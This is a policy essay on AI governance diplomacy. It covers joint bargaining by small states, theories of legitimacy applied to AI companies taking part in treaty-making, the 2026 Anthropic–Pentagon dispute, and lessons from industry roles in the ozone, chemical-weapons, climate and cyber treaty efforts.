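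A small state can also test AI models on abilities that larger states ignore. Miðeind, the company that worked with OpenAI on Icelandic, publishes a ranking of how well models handle the language. The ranking costs little and gives developers a reason to compete. If Iceland keeps some of the test questions secret, it can reuse them on every new model, whereas it could give away its training data only once.

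Small states would probably have to bargain together to get concessions that cost a developer a lot of money. Suppose ten of them want a developer to let a shared laboratory test each new model a month before release, which would cost the developer $30 million a year in staff, security and delay. Each country's contracts bring the developer a profit of $8 million a year (all these numbers are invented). The developer would rather lose any one of these customers than agree. But if all ten refuse to buy without the tests, it would lose $80 million a year, so agreeing would be cheaper.

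Governments already join together to buy medicines. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean through a common fund, and small islands pay the same price as Brazil. In 2018, Belgium and the Netherlands negotiated jointly over Spinraza, a very expensive drug for a rare muscle disease.

Joint bargaining has two main weaknesses. It can be slow, because the members must first agree among themselves. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU, which bought Covid-19 vaccines for all its members, started later than Britain and the United States. The supplier can also break up the group by offering some members a private discount. In the example, the developer would still agree if six of the ten countries left, because the other four would be worth $32 million to it, but not if seven left. Members could make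 this harder by agreeing to show one another their contracts, which would also let each of them see what the others had paid.

AI is in some ways harder for countries to buy jointly than vaccines. Rwanda and Iceland can use the same vaccine, but they need AI that works in different languages and complies with different laws. They could still negotiate together for terms they both need, such as safety testing, notice before a model is withdrawn, and the right to move their data to another supplier, and negotiate the rest separately.

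## By what right companies take part

A government that cannot test AI models itself has a practical reason to invite companies that can to international talks, but this does not give the companies a right to be there. Their expertise is a good reason to ask for their advice, but it does not entitle them to a vote. Frontier developers also own most of the technology under discussion. Whether expertise and ownership together entitle them to help write international rules is a question about legitimacy, the right to make rules for others.

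### Input, output and procedure

In 1999 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in the European Union. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) connects them to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy is government by and of the people, which means that those who live under a rule had a part in making it, usually through elections. Output legitimacy is government for the people, which means that the rule solves the problem it was meant to address. Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy because Europeans lacked the shared identity that would let them make decisions as one people.

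Schmidt added "throughput", the procedure between input and output. She asks whether decision-makers are accountable, whether citizens can find out how decisions are made, and whether organised groups can get a hearing. She calls this government *with* the people, extending Lincoln's phrase.

A company is hard to place in this scheme. A developer that answers a ministry's written questions contributes to procedure. If it claims to speak for its hundreds of millions of users, it is claiming to provide input. If the ministry adopts the developer's draft, the draft becomes output. Schmidt admits that interest groups in Brussels blur the categories in the same way.

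### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Unlike the EU, bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council have no parliament. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a separate standard of legitimacy for them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). The paper begins by separating two meanings of the term. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right, which an opinion poll cannot establish.

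If an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to follow its rules whether or not they like each one. Buchanan and Keohane call such a reason content-independent. For example, someone who joins a chess club and agrees to its rules has a reason to follow even the rules they find silly.

They reject two simpler tests. One is the consent of states. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on, while a small democracy can hardly afford to stay out of the WTO, which makes its consent less than voluntary. The other is global democracy, which is out of reach because there is no world public that debates common problems, let alone a world parliament. Their own standard has three parts:

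- democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to the institution;
- the institution does not persist in serious injustice, provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and acts in line with its own procedures and goals;
- outsiders can get the information they need to check this, and can challenge the institution's goals and the question of whom it answers to.

Meeting each of the three requirements in the middle part strengthens an institution's claim to legitimacy, but an institution could fail one or two and still be legitimate, for instance if the alternatives were grim and it was able and willing to improve.

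The requirement about information is the most important one for corporate diplomacy. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let the buyer bring a mechanic. The buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with the car without knowing what. Buchanan and Keohane presume in favour of openness but allow exceptions, because negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which can make the talks fail.

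This standard can show whether an institution becomes more or less legitimate when a company joins it, but it doesn't apply to the company itself. The answer may also depend on whose acceptance the institution needs. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, starts from the communities that must accept an institution's authority instead of assuming that democracy is always the test. Engineers might accept a testing standard because competent people wrote it, and voters because their parliament approved it. Giving companies a seat could therefore make the institution more legitimate to engineers but less legitimate to voters.

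### Being heard, being consulted and having a veto

People who argue about a "seat at the table" often mean quite different things by it.

| Role | What the company can do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Send evidence and arguments, which officials may ignore | The rule affects the company |
| Being consulted | See drafts and comment, and get reasons if officials disagree | The company knows something the drafters need |
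| Having a veto | Stop the rule | The company has authority to decide for everyone whom the rule binds |

A company needs very little justification to be heard, and the same justification covers its staff, competitors and critics. Consultation takes up officials' time and lets the company shape the text, so someone should be able to explain why this company gets to see the draft. A veto would give the company the same standing as a state in a body that decides by consensus. The company's knowledge and the fact that it is affected are not enough to justify that, because many other people are also affected.

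Informal meetings make it hard to tell which role a company has. Nobody at Évian had to say whether the executives were witnesses, advisers or parties. A company that is officially there only to give its views can also end up with something close to a veto if the government will not act without its cooperation.

### One rule, adopted twice

Suppose a rule bars developers from releasing a model that can break into hospitals or power grids until an independent laboratory has tested it for 30 days. The same wording could be adopted in two ways. In the first, seven elected leaders and the heads of a dozen AI companies settle it at a closed lunch, and the companies start to comply the next week. In the second, 120 states negotiate for three years, publish their drafts, take comments from anyone, and ask their parliaments to ratify a treaty.

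If everyone complies, a hospital in Nairobi is equally safe under either version. Because the output is the same, any difference in legitimacy has to come from who took part and how.

The difference matters when somebody wants to change the rule or break it. Suppose that after a year the companies want to cut the test from 30 days to 10. Under the treaty, Kenya can object and demand reasons. Under the lunch agreement, the same guests can change the rule at another lunch. A Chinese developer that wasn't invited to the lunch may keep to the 30 days if it finds the rule sensible, but it has little reason to do so once it thinks the rule is foolish. If China has ratified the treaty, the developer has a reason to comply whatever it thinks of the rule, and Chinese law can back that up.

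### The case for a company seat

The usual argument for including companies is that those who control a technology must be party to its rules, that they know things others do not, and that rules made without them fail.

**Control.** The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has made the best-known case that control has moved to companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), he argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between the West and China or between rich and poor countries. Machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Chesterman compares the companies' power to that of the East India Company.

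*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), an October review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, puts more weight on what states can still do than that January essay did. Maas writes "we" more than 400 times when he discusses what to do about AI, and Chesterman asks who this "we" is. States can regulate markets, restrict chips and impose costs on firms. Companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. The people who hold these two kinds of power may want to use them for different purposes.

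The control premise establishes that rules have to reach the companies, but not that the companies must be party to the rules or consent to them. No developer signs the treaty in the example. States turn it into national law, which binds developers whether or not they agree, as it binds airlines and drug makers. Anthropic obeyed the American export order in June 2026 without having been party to it.

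The premise is stronger for countries whose laws cannot reach the companies. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, an informal promise from American developers might protect Kenya more than the treaty would. But Kenya can want that promise without wanting the companies to write the rule. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty to do something merely because it has the resources. Assuming that companies have a right to make rules because they can build models is a similar mistake.

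One argument for including companies is that they know things the drafters of a rule need to know. A developer may know that 30 days is too short to find certain dangers, or that a laboratory will miss most of them if it tests a model with the safety filters on. Drafters who don't learn this will write a worse rule, so this knowledge justifies consulting companies.

It does not justify the lunch, though. A chief executive seldom knows how long a test takes. The company's engineers do, and they could explain it in writing to the treaty's drafters, so that academics and government testers could check it for mistakes. At the lunch, the only other experts are likely to be competitors with much the same interest in the answer. People outside the companies also have relevant knowledge. A technician in Nairobi knows how many months the hospital needs to update its old machines, which matters if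 the 30 days are meant to give hospitals time.

The premise does not support a veto either, because someone can know exactly how likely an attack is without knowing how much risk other people should have to accept.

Companies have an incentive to make their knowledge look more exclusive than it is. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024, and found the same rhetorical moves in both despite their very different styles. Each man denies being a prophet and then prophesies, presents very advanced AI as the next step in history, admits risks within a hopeful story, and implies that firms like his own are indispensable. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett did not study whether readers believed them. Altman and Amodei may also be right about the future. Still, a government that invites a company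 because it believes only the company understands AI should check whether that belief came from the companies themselves.

The claim that rules made without AI companies fail can mean that officials who don't understand the technology will write rules that cannot work. Consulting the companies solves that problem. The claim can also mean that companies will resist a rule they never agreed to, by complying as slowly as possible or by lobbying parliaments not to ratify it. They might well do this, and a sensible negotiator would take it into account. The ability to make a rule fail gives companies bargaining power, and a government may have to give way to it. But it doesn't give them a right to help make the rule, just as being good at hiding pollution doesn't give a factory owner a vote on pollution laws.

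Companies can settle a rule with a few leaders over lunch faster than states can negotiate a treaty, and a model that can shut down a power grid might appear during the three years the treaty takes. If the realistic alternative is no rule at all, Buchanan and Keohane's standard allows a flawed arrangement that its members are able and willing to correct. This is the best argument for letting companies take part in this way, but it only supports a temporary rule.

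### The case against

Critics object first that nobody elected the companies. Central bankers are also unelected, and Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, recall Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies delegate some decisions to judges, prosecutors, central bankers and technical agencies. But a legislature gave the central bank its task and can change it, while no legislature asked OpenAI to look after the world's hospitals.

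The example also shows that a comparison based on elections does not wholly favour the treaty. The seven leaders at the lunch all won elections, while some of the 120 governments behind the treaty never held a free one. The lunch has some input legitimacy for a French voter, at least if the French president made the decision, but none for a Kenyan, because nobody at the lunch answers to Kenyans.

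The companies do answer to their investors. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar complaint about the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman describes a mismatch in which the users who have an interest in limiting AI lack the leverage to do it, and the companies with that leverage have no interest in limits that would reduce their profits. In the example, a shorter test would save the companies money and leave the hospitals with the added risk.

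OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Chesterman's claim is too strong if it means that companies never accept costly limits, since Anthropic gave up Pentagon business over two of them. Still, it is risky for the public to depend on a company's willingness to accept such limits.

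The remaining objection is that companies take up places and speaking time that others need. At the Évian lunch, each leader and executive had at most about five minutes to speak. Most governments were not there, which is common in AI diplomacy. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of them.

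| Regional group | States party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

Only seven states were party to all seven initiatives, but that figure means little because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no state outside the G7 could have joined. The count of 118 states party to none of them does not have this problem, though it would be far lower if the advisory body had included UN initiatives.

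The count makes the companies' invitations harder to defend, but it does not show that companies pushed anyone out. Clubs such as the G7 and the OECD excluded these states long before AI companies mattered. The forums with the most states, such as the UN, have the least influence over developers. Chesterman observes that UN member states often strongly oppose direct participation by companies, and that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 they made commitments themselves but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

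### At most "quasi-sovereigns"

In the spring of 2020, many governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, offered a tool that kept records on people's phones, so health authorities could not build a central database. Britain and Germany accepted these terms after their own attempts ran into trouble. France refused and built a separate app.

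Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, uses this episode to separate control from authority. Two companies had exercised control by limiting what elected governments could do about an epidemic. This may have protected privacy, but Roberts argues that a sovereign also needs legitimacy, which requires some form of public consent.

By this standard, large technology companies have little input legitimacy over AI. Users accept the terms of service, but often because they have no good alternative. Many of the people AI affects are not users and never agreed to any terms, for example someone whom police software marks as a likely offender. When companies consult the public, they tend to ask small groups about vague values and not about the companies' business model.

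Roberts finds the output side more mixed. AI products have improved education and health care, but have also contributed to biased hiring and to surveillance. Their popularity does not prove that they benefit society, because people can like a product that harms someone else. Roberts concludes that the companies are at most "quasi-sovereigns" over AI, and recommends outside audits and disclosure to narrow the gap.

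The comparison is arguably too kind to states. Roberts accepts that authoritarian governments might claim legitimacy based on their performance, whereas Buchanan and Keohane think a government that systematically violates human rights has no legitimacy to offer. The argument is also mainly about Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear in it as newer firms that depend on those companies' money. But its central point applies to any frontier developer. It counts against letting companies rule alone and is compatible with consulting them.

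### Whom the public trusts

Surveys measure legitimacy in the sociological sense. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not.

In another Pew report from 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively, so many of those who distrust companies must also distrust the government. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that roughly seven in ten people favoured regulation by government and industry together, and slightly more wanted international rules.

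None of these questions was about companies negotiating with heads of state. The answers fit a role for companies under public supervision better than a veto, but respondents who say industry should be involved may mean anything from a hearing to a joint committee.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over who may decide how the military uses AI. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

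Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

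The Pentagon's claim to decide rests on input from voters, who elect the president. The president appoints the secretary with the Senate's consent, and Congress and the courts can restrain them both. If a supplier could forbid lawful operations, it would be making military policy without any of these checks. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they use it. The appeals court's majority accepted this concern, holding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised.

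Anthropic could answer that it was setting terms for its own product and not for the armed forces, which remained free to buy from someone else. Amodei also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. In the argument about weapons he was claiming to know how the models perform, while the argument about surveillance concerned what the law ought to be. A company has no special authority on that question, though it need not help with something it thinks wrong.

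A refusal to sell is much weaker than a veto when the buyer has alternatives, and the Pentagon had several. Both Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's decision to end the contract therefore needed little justification. The supply chain label goes further than ending the contract, because it also keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other power by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the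 Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work, and that Anthropic was considering further review.

Neither ruling settles who should set the limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Congress has a better claim than Anthropic or the Pentagon, because its members answer to the people the surveillance would affect. A statute would also bind every supplier and every later defence secretary. Anthropic's prohibitions covered only Claude, so the Pentagon could avoid them by changing supplier.

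## When industries have helped or blocked treaties

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, including one on AI, so an industry that can sway senators affects what the president can offer other countries. Industries helped to bring about treaties on the ozone layer and chemical weapons, and worked against one on the climate. Microsoft asked for a treaty on cyberattacks but did not get one.

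### Putnam's two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game that a leader plays at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables. Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval a deal needs at home, including approval that involves no formal vote. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an agreement and it collapses.

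He uses "win-set" to mean all the agreements that a country would approve at home. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose they are negotiating how many days a laboratory must test each new AI model before release. Country A's legislature would accept up to 40 days and country B's insists on at least 30, so they can agree on anything from 30 to 40. If A's developers persuade their legislature to accept no more than 32, A's negotiator gets a better deal, since she can truthfully say that a longer test would never pass. If the developers push the limit down to 20, no deal is possible. If they support the treaty and the limit rises to 60, a deal becomes much easier to reach, though B can now demand a longer test.

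Industries matter in domestic negotiations over a treaty because, as Putnam expects, the people with the most to gain or lose have special influence over ratification. Companies also compare the treaty with what would happen without one. A company that would be comfortable if the talks failed has little reason to compromise, but it may support a treaty it dislikes if it fears something worse.

Internal divisions can make a country easier to reach agreement with. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not have won without that pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. A company that breaks with the rest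 of its industry can help a negotiator in the same way.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions. But it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

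DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, it backed international limits on CFCs. It had in mind roughly a freeze, but the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

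DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing and the company's earlier promise fit this account. But in 1986, when DuPont first accepted limits, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers and regulators had turned against spray cans that used them, leaving producers with too many factories, and prices had not outpaced inflation for over a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skills to make them. Customers would pay that price only if governments took CFCs off the market, but they would not resist very hard, because the chemical was a small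 part of the cost of a refrigerator.

A popular version of this explanation holds that DuPont already had the substitutes. Dialogue Earth notes that the company patented a process for making the leading one in 1980. Edward Parson, who wrote *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the negotiations, disagrees in a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He writes that DuPont reported in 1979 that every candidate had serious problems and would need ten years of research, then stopped the research and gave the same assessment in 1986. The threat of regulation drove companies to look for breakthroughs, and the important ones came from early 1988 onwards, after governments had agreed on the cuts.

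Parson traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper whose authors believed executives of ICI, DuPont's British rival. He does not name the paper, but Maxwell co-wrote one on the same subject in the same journal that year. Maxwell and Briscoe are more careful, reporting only that European producers suspected a breakthrough, and they agree that the candidates of the 1970s were too toxic or too expensive.

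In 1986, DuPont knew which chemicals to try but not whether they would work. Profit alone doesn't explain its behaviour well because, according to Parson, the American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the 50% cut. A company counting on a windfall should have been pleased. DuPont may have objected mainly to the speed, since it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

Fear of regulation at home explains more of DuPont's support for a treaty. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of earlier American restrictions on spray cans, while European companies kept selling. The science made further regulation likely, and by 1986 a DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobbying group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The prospect of selling substitutes made regulation easier to accept, and a treaty would at least bind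 ICI and the French company Atochem too. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on assurances that the Europeans would gain no advantage.

### Chemical companies and inspections

American companies that had made poison gas during the First World War successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such gas. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans making and holding chemical weapons as well as using them.

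The chemical industry had changed its mind by 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives three reasons. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They thought they would get a better treaty by helping to write it. Opposing a ban would also have hurt their public image after the anger over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War.

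Inspection was the hard part of negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one step, so inspectors have to be able to enter ordinary factories. Companies worried that some inspectors would steal trade secrets. From 1989, trade associations from several countries met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, and the American association also tested the inspection procedures. The treaty limits routine inspections of plants that make common industrial chemicals to two a year, each lasting no more than 24 hours, with five days' notice. Companies may cover sensitive equipment.

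In 1991, the associations asked for inspections of many more plants. The draft treaty mainly covered factories in Western countries, and the associations wanted to spread the burden and make cheating harder elsewhere. The US government narrowed the proposal because it might have exposed secret military sites. On this point, the companies were willing to accept more inspection than their own government.

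The Senate's debate in 1997 covered national security as well as the effects on business, and opponents denied that the association spoke for American companies as a whole. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of an April hearing, the chairman, Jesse Helms, objected that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 companies. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who thought large firms' skill at dealing with bureaucracies was a barrier to smaller ones. Joe Biden, then a senator, answered that about 2,000 companies would have duties and that 90% of them would only have to fill in a short form. The association's president, Frederick Webber, said that only about 200 sites faced both reporting and inspections, and that most of them belonged to his members. An association of more than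 260 mostly small manufacturers also supported ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

Opponents also suspected the companies' motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that they might sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, a charge that outraged Webber. The companies did have a more ordinary commercial interest in the treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so if the Senate had refused to ratify it, failure would have been expensive, in Putnam's terms, for American exporters.

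The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to the Stimson Center. That was seven votes more than it needed. Ronald Reagan's administration had proposed a ban in 1984, and Congress had voted the next year to stop producing the weapons, so industry did not create the political will. But with a margin of seven, the treaty might well have failed if the industry had opposed it.

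### The Global Climate Coalition

The success in Montreal alarmed other industries. In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition to prevent similar mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) traces its growth from 16 to 79 member organisations within two years. Electricity, coal, steel and railway interests made up almost half of the membership on average, and the large oil companies belonged through their trade association.

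The coalition made three arguments, which it repeated for years:

- the science was uncertain;
- cuts would damage the economy;
- developing countries must take part too.

The first study it commissioned, in July 1989, estimated that a 20% cut in emissions by 2000 would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. The coalition became a separate organisation in 1991 so that it could attend the UN's 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro, where governments signed a climate convention without binding cuts. The coalition had lobbied for that outcome, but so had the George H. W. Bush administration.

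The argument about developing countries was especially effective at both of Putnam's tables, domestic and international. It appealed to American voters who worried about losing jobs abroad, and developing countries would not accept the commitments it called for. In July 1997, the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, set binding targets only for richer countries. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Putnam calls this kind of failure involuntary defection, because a leader may want to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home.

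Brulle concludes that the coalition played an important part in obstructing climate action. It probably did, but it is hard to say how much it changed the result. Its recorded spending was only $8.3 million, American unions also opposed Kyoto, and the unanimous vote suggests that many senators needed no persuading. The coalition may have mainly given those senators respectable reasons for their vote.

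The coalition never changed its position, but some members did. Environmental activists protested at Shell's annual meeting in May 1997 against its membership, according to Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*. BP, Shell and Ford had all left by the end of 1999. They had other businesses and valuable brands, whereas a coal company had nothing else to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe expected in 1997 that a few industries would fight efforts to slow climate change because the cost would fall heavily on them, whereas the cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many industries.

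### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments for a treaty to protect civilians from state hackers in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposes that governments agree not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, or to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of keeping them for their own use. An independent body of experts, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Technology companies would act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that helped customers everywhere and never took part in an attack.

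Microsoft had reasons to want a treaty restricting state hacking. State hackers were attacking its products and customers, and it was spending $1 billion a year on security. It had little reason to object, because nearly all the new restrictions would have applied to governments. By December 2017 it was also promoting norms, which are standards of behaviour without legal force, as a step towards a treaty.

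No such treaty followed. In April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they promised to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack innocent people. Macron's Paris Call followed that November, but it binds nobody. The Michigan Journal of International Law's *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention* had predicted that the companies' own pledge was likeliest to succeed, since they can set standards for themselves faster than states can. (The UN did adopt a cybercrime convention in 2024, but it is mainly about prosecuting criminals.)

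Governments had strong reasons to refuse. Their intelligence agencies use unreported software flaws to spy, and an attacker can usually deny responsibility. In May 2017, three months after Smith's speech, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The attack was a good argument for Microsoft's treaty, but it also showed what the agencies would have to give up, and Microsoft could offer them little in exchange.

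### Four conditions for useful support

The two successes have several things in common that the failures mostly lack.

| Condition | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Climate | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industry has something else to sell | Probably, though unproven in 1987 | Yes, it had stopped making weapons | Not coal companies | Yes, but governments would bear the limits |
| The rule binds rivals equally | Yes, for the large producers | Yes, with trade limits on outsiders | No, Kyoto set no targets for developing countries | On paper, but states could cheat in secret |
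| Inspection costs are tolerable | Yes | Yes, after the industry helped design them | Not the main dispute | Doubtful for intelligence agencies |
| Governments already want to act | Yes, especially the United States | Yes | Europe did, the US Senate did not | No |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the conditions affect one another. A government determined to act, for instance, gives companies a reason to look for substitutes. Industry support is not always necessary, since governments concluded a tobacco treaty in 2003 against the industry's wishes. It is also not always good for the public, as with the TRIPS agreement on patents, which companies pushed for.

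### How far AI meets the conditions

By late 2026, frontier developers meet the first condition for some rules but not for others. If a treaty required a month of outside testing before release, a company could still sell the same model a month later. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would lose it few honest customers, much as the chemical industry lost no sales when governments banned nerve gas. But some proposals in 2026 would slow the development of more capable models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet the condition for a treaty like that. They depend on their next models to attract customers and investors, whereas DuPont also sold nylon and Lycra. Google and Meta could wait more easily because they earn most of their money from advertising.

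Parson's account of the ozone case offers some reason for optimism, because it suggests that a firm rule can make companies find a safer product. But chemists in 1986 had a list of possible substitutes and knew what a substitute had to do. Nobody can yet prove that current AI safety methods will work on more powerful systems, as Britain's AI Security Institute has warned. A deadline might speed up safety research, but governments can't count on that research to succeed in time.

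Equal treatment looks more achievable at first. Only a few companies build frontier models, just as only a few made most CFCs. Most of the world's computing power is in the United States and China, so those two governments could bind nearly every developer that matters. Developers that fear being singled out by a national order also have more to gain from common rules. The American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models off the market and left its competitors' on sale, much as the American restrictions on spray cans had hurt DuPont and spared ICI.

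China poses the difficulty, because the plans that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis published in 2026 all assume American leadership, which Chinese developers are unlikely to regard as equal treatment. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties also put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade with them. States could similarly restrict trade in AI chips, but models whose weights are already on the internet can spread across borders without trade.

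Inspections of AI companies could cost little compared with what the companies spend on computing. The bigger problem is the risk of theft. A chemical company can hide a machine from inspectors by putting a sheet over it, but an outsider who copies a model's weights has taken the product itself. Inspectors could avoid touching the weights by counting chips and measuring electricity use, but they would learn little about what a model can do. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors, which will give them some practice at being inspected, though a company can accept an auditor it has chosen much more easily than an inspector from a rival state.

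Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to notice than cheating on the CFC ban. CFCs escape into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, although a very large one needs a lot of electricity and many chips.

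Governments are less willing to limit AI than they were to limit CFCs or chemical weapons, and this is the largest gap between AI and those cases. The American delegation went to the ozone talks wanting to eliminate CFCs, and the American military was already giving up chemical weapons when the Senate voted on the treaty banning them, but no large military is giving up AI. The country that leads in AI expects economic and military advantages from it, whereas nobody expected such advantages from ozone depletion. Trump and Xi barely discussed AI safety in Beijing, and Trump wants the companies to police themselves.

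This could change quickly, since only about two years passed between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. If it does, the companies' position might change too. DuPont accepted international limits once it expected strict rules at home, but American AI companies have much less reason to expect such rules while the president prefers voluntary promises.

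## Whether companies can make an agreement on advanced AI feasible

In 2026, some frontier developers asked for limits before any government had seriously threatened to slow them down. Anthropic's leaders went furthest, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI later backed slower development. All of them expected other companies to slow down too, and Anthropic also wanted other countries to join, which would require an international agreement.

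An agreement is feasible if it meets three requirements. Each party must expect to do better with it than without it. The parties must be able to check whether the others are keeping it, so a ban that nobody can monitor is not feasible even if every government wants it. They must also be able to punish a breach heavily enough that no party gains by cheating.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

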